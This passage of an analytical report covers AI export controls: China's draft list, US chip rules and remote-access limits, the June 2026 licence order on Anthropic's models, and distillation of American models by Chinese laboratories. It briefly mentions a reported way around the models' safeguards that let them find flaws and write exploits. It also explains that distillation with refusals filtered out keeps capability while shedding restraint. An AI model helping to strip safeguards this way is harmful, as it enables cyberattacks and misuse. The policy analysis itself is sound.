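
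The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. It justified the AI items mainly on safety grounds. It proposed to ban exports of AI systems that write and mutate malicious code on their own, and to require licences for technology that helps find software flaws, because criminals or hostile groups could use such tools against power grids, defence systems and government networks. The spokesperson said the aim was to keep AI under human control.

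The explanation is convincing for those items but less so for the large models. A developer would get an automatic licence to publish the weights of a top-ten model to everyone, including criminals, but would need an ordinary licence to install the same model for one identified bank. A government worried mainly about misuse would do the reverse. The difference makes more sense if officials want to know who is paying for Chinese technology and to stop a foreign company from taking over a closed system.

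Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has to prevent core technology from flowing out. 荣 argues from the order of events that the Manus case pushed the policy forward. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the July proposals included closer oversight of foreign acquisitions of companies that make agents, which supports 荣's argument.

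Other readers see the draft as a bargaining position. 荣 writes that the list gives China leverage in talks on AI governance. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator cited by China Money Network, thought the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce with Washington was, and warned that the United States might retaliate. The draft appeared weeks after Xi Jinping's visit to America, where the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and start talks about AI. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics was calmer, pointing out that an export control is usually not a ban.

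The draft would do little to slow American AI. American chip controls hurt China because its developers have trouble replacing Nvidia's best chips. No American frontier laboratory is known to depend in the same way on a closed Chinese model or chip design, and American developers can still download whatever Chinese developers publish. The list would have more effect if the ministries later moved open-source releases from automatic licences to ordinary ones. Foreign companies that had built products on Chinese models could keep the versions they had, but they could get the next one only if Beijing gave the developer permission to release it.

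## American export controls on AI chips

American developers need little that China could withhold, but Chinese developers still depend heavily on chips that American companies design. The United States has restricted the sale of those chips to China since October 2022, which is the most direct attempt by any country to use its own laws to slow a rival's AI development. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the newest rule, which is intended to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

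### Why Washington can cut off the supply

A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of specialised processors, and only a few firms can carry out each stage of making them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and its main competitors, AMD and Google, are also American. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other chipmaking tools come from American firms such as Applied Materials and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

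All these firms are in the United States or in states friendly to it. China would have to replace every stage to be independent, and a single advanced factory can cost more than $20 billion and take years to build. Chips are much easier to withhold than software, because a developer can copy a published model in an afternoon.

American export controls still depend partly on allies. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023, after American lobbying, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some other chipmaking equipment. Their rules still differ from American ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

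### How the rules cover a factory in Taiwan

American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States, and foreign goods that contain more than a small share of American parts. An AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai may contain no American parts at all. The foreign direct product rule covers it anyway, because TSMC makes its chips with American technology. The seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, if three conditions hold:

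1. The chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
2. It is a kind of product that the rule lists, such as a chip above a set level of performance.
3. It is going to a country, company or use that the rule lists.

The United States cannot close a factory in Taiwan, but it could forbid American firms to send TSMC the software, tools and spare parts its factories need. Customers in North America also provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. TSMC would therefore lose far more by defying American export controls than by turning away a Chinese order. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied a version of these controls to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making chips for the company within months. Seagate, which makes disk drives, kept supplying Huawei and in 2023 agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

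The October 2022 controls extended this approach to AI chips for China as a whole. Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added chipmaking tools that foreign companies build with American technology. The rule applies worldwide to advanced chips, and the latest changes kept that scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

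The rule works only if the factory knows who its customer is. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied matching parts to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these pieces. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show this.

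### From the first controls to the H200

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by bit length prevents a designer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers, which take more work to process.

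The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it by dropping the link-speed condition and adding limits on smaller chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368.

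The H20 showed a weakness in TPP as a measure. The chip has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but moves data to and from its memory faster. Training a model takes a lot of processing power, while running one often depends more on memory speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but very useful for running models, especially reasoning models, which produce long chains of text before they answer.

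In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to regulate AI chip exports to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or Diffusion Rule, let close allies buy freely, set limits for most other countries and kept the existing ban on sales to China. It also controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. American companies and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

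The second Trump administration also changed its mind about which chips China could buy. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

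In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by having the bureau review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that TSMC's chips were routed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. In three years the most powerful Nvidia chip China could legally buy had gone from the H800 to the H20, to nothing, back to the H20 and then to the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

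Nvidia has now chosen to stop the sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that his interim successor, Colette Kress, announced the halt five days later, after a quarter in which the company sold $2.4 billion worth. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the January policy, so Nvidia or a competitor could resume sales under licence. Nvidia's newer and stronger chips still cannot be sold to China.

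### How much computing power China has

Two estimates put American AI computing power at five to seven times China's. Kahl's figure of seven counts what each country's companies own or control. Epoch AI counted chips by location, and estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Epoch AI's data covered only a fraction of existing clusters, and Chinese companies have a reason not to publicize theirs.

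American cloud companies also spend much more than Chinese ones, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still only $7.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Chinese developers' statements are better evidence that the controls have an effect. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, a model released in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its having been trained with less compute than the leading closed models. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI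 could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

These companies want to buy more chips, so they have an interest in complaining. But Lin was speaking at a conference in Beijing, and DeepSeek gained nothing by pointing out a flaw in its own model. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips is also consistent with what the companies said.

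Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Its Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths that of an H100. Huawei also sells a system that links 384 of these chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the system does about 1.7 times as much calculation as Nvidia's 72-chip rack and uses about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than it can make better chips.

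Huawei has difficulty making enough AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. A Reuters investigation found that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but it had yet to produce a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

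The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports, court cases and traders' advertisements, which reveal only some of the trade.

Converting each supply to H100 equivalents, by TPP, makes them comparable. The H20 figure is SemiAnalysis's forecast of sales for 2024. The last row comes from AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which reports on records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November.

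| Source of chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales in 2024 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, at most | 200,000 | 158,000, if all were 910Cs |
| Smuggling in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 | 140,000, if all were H100s |
| American licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | 879,000, if all matched the H200 |

In six months the Trump administration approved up to five times as much computing power as Huawei could make in a year. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". If an H200 sells for about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in one quarter would equal some 80,000 chips, which is still about half of Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025.

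Licensing policy can therefore matter more than smuggling. An administration can slow Chinese AI most easily by refusing to license the chips, and it could undo years of controls by granting the licences.

### Whether controls preserve a lead or create a competitor

Amodei made the best-known case for the controls in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had contributed to a fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. Many investors had concluded that a Chinese company could match American models with few chips, which would have made the controls useless. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's V3 model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in the price of training. Companies that find a cheaper method spend the savings on a larger model, so better methods do not reduce the demand for chips.

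Amodei expected that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips. Amodei thought that many of them had been legal when DeepSeek bought them and that smugglers had probably supplied others. He argued that smuggling 50,000 chips is feasible but smuggling millions is much harder. If the controls held, the United States and its allies would have the strongest models to themselves, at least for a time.

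Even a stolen model needs chips to run. If one country can run a million copies of an AI researcher and its rival can run only a hundred thousand copies of the same model, the first will probably progress faster. The controls would therefore keep some of their value even if China's models became as good as America's.

Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia had an interest in selling chips to them. According to Technopolis News, Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. He argued that Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, whose revenue would pay for better chips, and that Chinese programmers would learn to write for Huawei's systems. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to threaten to stop them.

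China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan the next year. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a large group of guaranteed customers. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia because its chips were better and its software was familiar, but the controls took that choice away. Alibaba, which also designs chips, now calls its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful in China.

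Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 in 2025 fits both accounts. It suggests China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sold, which weakens Huang's claim that sales would keep China dependent. But Chinese officials had already seen how suddenly an American ban could stop the supply, so the controls may have caused some of that reluctance.

Critics also argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each H800 to manage communication, which helped them work around the slow links that Nvidia had installed because of the 2022 rule. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s. But DeepSeek then published its methods, and American developers could apply them to many more chips. An efficient method closes the gap only if extra chips stop helping much, or if the developer that is behind keeps its method secret.

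Both cases can be right, but about different years. Suppose, using invented figures, that China would add 100 units of computing power a year without controls, nearly all of it imported. With controls, it gets 10 units a year from smuggling and rental, while its own factories make 20 in the first year and increase output by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Added that year with controls | Running total with controls | Running total without |
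|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 55 | 125 | 300 |
| 5 | 111 | 314 | 500 |
| 7 | 238 | 713 | 700 |

China's annual supply under the controls overtakes what it would have been without them in the fifth year, and its cumulative supply does so in the seventh. If domestic output grew by only 25 percent a year, the annual supply would not catch up until the eighth year. The example favours critics of the controls because it assumes that imports would never have grown. It mainly shows that the argument depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows and when AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects the decisive models in 2027 should favour the controls even if they produce a stronger Huawei in 2032, but anyone who expects a contest lasting decades has reason to worry about that outcome.

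Better evidence could distinguish between the two accounts. If the controls preserve a lead, Chinese developers should fall further behind when the United States tightens them and catch up when it relaxes them, after a delay of perhaps a year while companies install the chips. If the controls mainly create a competitor, orders for Huawei and its suppliers should jump after each tightening, and Chinese factories should improve faster than they did before 2022. Investigators would need to compare growth in usable chips, because a factory may discard much of the output it announces.

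The size of the American lead is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the controls work. Senators wrote in November that China was six to nine months behind, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The gap Amodei described in January 2025 was seven to ten months. A steady lead might mean that the controls have achieved nothing, or that they have prevented China from closing the gap. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, takes the second view, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the latest rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

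That rule is an unusually good test because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. If companies that rented most of their chips abroad now release models later than companies with chips in China, the rule is the most likely reason.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent many chips that it could not import. A data centre in Malaysia would buy the chips, and the Chinese company would send it data over a network and get back a trained model, so no chip entered China. Buying chips abroad was already restricted. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed American licences to buy advanced chips since November 2023, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could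 rent them from a Malaysian company that owned them.

On 16 November, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule restricting remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to align limits on remote access with those on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The rule has two main parts.

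The first part requires a licence if a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but Morrison Foerster reads it as depending on where the customer is headquartered. The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies are exempt from the second part if the exporter reports its shipments.

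A data centre in Norway with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Alibaba without passing the threshold, but its supplier would need a licence if it wanted to rent Alibaba 800. The rule also covers later changes, so the data centre could not buy chips for Norwegian customers and then transfer them to Alibaba. An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings that it networks to work as one. The threshold seems to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, which would mean that Alibaba and Tencent could not each rent 500 H100s there without a licence.

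Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,824 gives 758 chips. For other chips the limit depends on their TPP:

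| Chip | TPP | Chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

At full speed, 758 H100s perform 758 × 989 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might achieve 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fortieth of the threshold in China's draft export list.

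DeepSeek's V3 provides a check on this calculation. DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. At the limit of 758 chips, that would take 153 days. A Chinese company could therefore, without a licence, rent enough computing power in one data centre to train a model like V3. DeepSeek itself used a cluster of 2,048 chips, 2.7 times the limit.

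A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size American developers reached in 2024, could do about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in the same 100 days, or 130 times as much. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for small companies and academic research, but not for a typical frontier training run.

A company could still gain access to 7,500 H100s, for example, by using ten unconnected data centres with 750 each. It could not easily use them for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and connected sites would count together toward a single threshold. But it could run different experiments at each site, or serve customers from all ten and free its chips in China for training. It could do the same with chips rented under the exemption for recommendation systems, which choose what users of shops and social media see. That exemption comes with reporting duties,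 because the same chips can train a language model.

### What the rule may cost Chinese developers

Early reactions suggest that the rule matters to Chinese companies. ABC News reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Lau had little reason to alarm investors needlessly. Although executives sometimes blame outside events for their own delays, he was describing a loss that had only just begun.

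IFP estimated in October, before the rule, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of this access and found no replacement, it would have two-thirds of the compute it expected. That amounts to a delay of two to four months by Alexander's rule of thumb for converting compute into time. This is a high estimate of the loss, because some rental will continue below the threshold or under licence, and Huawei will replace some of the rest.

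A delay of two to four months is still large compared with a public lead of about three months. If the full delay occurred, it would roughly double the time American companies could spend on safety under Amodei's condition. This is the clearest example so far of how an export control might address the objection that a safety rule lets China catch up.

### Megaspeed and doubts about enforcement

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The rentals could have been legal before November, but investigators were asking whether some of the hardware had gone to China itself.

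The investigation of Megaspeed was slow. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing signs of diversion. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over. Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating the company, which says its business is lawful.

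On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses him of paying for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging to ship the servers to China. He allegedly worked with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and with a former Super Micro sales manager to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors did not charge Megaspeed or Super Micro. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

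If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, the alleged scheme involved about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. DeepSeek reportedly owned about that many at the start of 2025, so one group of smugglers may have been able to supply a leading laboratory.

The defendants' situations also show how far American enforcement extends. Liaw is awaiting trial in the United States, while Shao and the sales manager are fugitives. The indictment includes a photograph of Shao visiting a manufacturer's office in California in January 2025. American officers could have arrested him there if the prosecutors' case had been ready, but they have no power to arrest him in China.

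Enforcing the new rule will be harder than stopping a shipment, because a data centre can change its customers without moving any chips across a border and creating customs records. Suppliers must find out who ultimately controls a customer, and a Chinese company can rent computing power through a front company. A start-up could also move its headquarters to Singapore, as Manus did, and might then fall outside the rule. Beijing has been restricting founders from making such moves for its own reasons, which may help Washington enforce its chip controls.

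BIS also has few people to carry out checks. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. American agents needed Singapore's cooperation to enter Megaspeed's premises, and they will need Malaysia's or Thailand's cooperation to enter premises there. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. A government that wants more data centres also has a reason to cooperate, because it needs American chips to fill them. Some members of Congress also want to require the chips to be trackable, and treaty proposals use the same technology.

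Divisions within the administration may be a bigger problem. BIS said publicly that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Treasury Secretary Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

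On 20 November Trump said that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them all, but the rule contains no such ban. EconoTimes reports that he promised "tremendous penalties" but had not briefed his officials. Companies deciding whether to build in Malaysia must guess which policy will apply by the time the chips arrive. Chinese companies have watched Washington ban, permit and tax the same products since 2025, so they have good reason to buy from Huawei even when Nvidia is allowed to sell.

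## Models, copied outputs and published weights that cross borders

A trained model is a file, so it is easier to move across borders than chips, which smugglers need servers, shippers and false paperwork to move. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send to another continent in a little over three hours. A model's abilities can also spread without the file, because foreigners can use the model over a network and rival developers can train their own models on its answers.

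### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, under export law, it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, or to give any foreign national access to them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press accounts that an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could have had the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models this way, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

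The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore applied to an Indian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in Delhi. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, saying it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

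Lutnick relied on two existing powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Such a notice takes effect without a published rule or public consultation.

Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the agency lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation is tied to listed countries, but Lutnick's letter applied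 to foreigners of every nationality. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after the company also agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

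An export power had thus given the government a say in when an American company could sell to Americans, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The government could also use this power quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration, and reports that OpenAI did not want the process to become "the long-term default". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation. OpenAI had good reason to take part, because a competitor had just lost its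 best products for two weeks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only.

RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which is probably too short to test that prediction. But the episode weakens a common argument against domestic rules. The administration rejected a slowdown because of China, yet it also held back the country's strongest models because it feared what China might do with them.

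### The control on exporting weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that wanted to serve Asian customers from a data centre in Malaysia might have needed a licence to copy the weights there, but its customers could have used the model over a network without one.

The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The second exemption made the control on any given model temporary. Once a developer in Hangzhou, for example, published the weights of a better model, an American company could export its older one freely, since little was left to protect. The Trump administration, which was not enforcing the rule, formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. The Commerce Department can still write to a particular company, as it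 did in June, but a developer cannot know in advance which of its models will prompt a letter.

### How a developer trains on another model's answers

Controls on model weights do not prevent distillation, which requires only the ability to ask a model questions. For example, a developer that wants its own model to get better at repairing software could ask another model to fix bugs, then train its model on the answers.

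1. It collects several hundred thousand tasks, each with a faulty program and a request to fix it.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers with any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running each repaired program to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student and asks the teacher for more examples of whatever the student still gets wrong.

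In the fourth step, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher wrote "return" at some point in a program, and the student gave that token a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability, and at 0.8 the error falls to 0.22. After many millions of adjustments, the student tends to continue a problem as the teacher would.

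Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that laboratories routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer distilling its own model has an advantage over an outsider because it can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next words, instead of only the words the teacher outputs.

DeepSeek provided good evidence of how much capability can transfer through a model's outputs when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1. The Qwen model then scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's examples, the model scored 47 percent and the training cost more.

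But the Qwen model was already capable before DeepSeek began. A student model needs that earlier training, which takes its own chips and data, and serving it to customers takes more chips. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or design, and it learns little about subjects that the teacher's copied outputs don't cover. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would probably still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Outsiders also can't collect outputs from a model that its developer keeps in-house.

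When a developer trains a model on another model's answers, the new model picks up the original's skill more reliably than its caution. If the developer first removes every answer in which the original refused to help, the new model can keep the original's ability but lose much of its restraint.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) breaks down the February total among three laboratories, and ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the Alibaba figures.

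| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges alleged | Fraudulent accounts alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 |

The Alibaba exchanges took place over the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so the company could not have caught the accounts by volume alone. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the answers totalled about 58 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, they would have cost less than $1 million, far less than training a frontier model.

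DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges amount to under a fifth of the examples in its own Qwen experiment, and they cannot explain much of its progress unless it copied far more from other companies. Lawfare reports that Google has also described an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries.

The American government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models through proxy accounts, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said Beijing probably knew about it.

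The agencies inferred the "critical core" from the scale and sophistication of the copying. They did not measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. Most of the listed models came out after DeepSeek first released R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. These problems don't disprove the copying, but they are a reason to treat the agencies' broader conclusion with care.

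The accusation about Kimi K3 fits the timeline better. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released shortly before Lutnick's order. K3 was in public rankings by August, so if the allegation is true, Moonshot presumably collected the data in the few days before the withdrawal or soon after it ended. A longer withdrawal might have made K3 weaker.

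The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the laboratories appears to have responded to the 2026 figures in detail. In 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the charge, but its denial covered only one American company and one stage of training. It told the journal's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that it had trained the base model on web pages that included AI-written text.

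### Sanctions for stolen secrets, not for distillation

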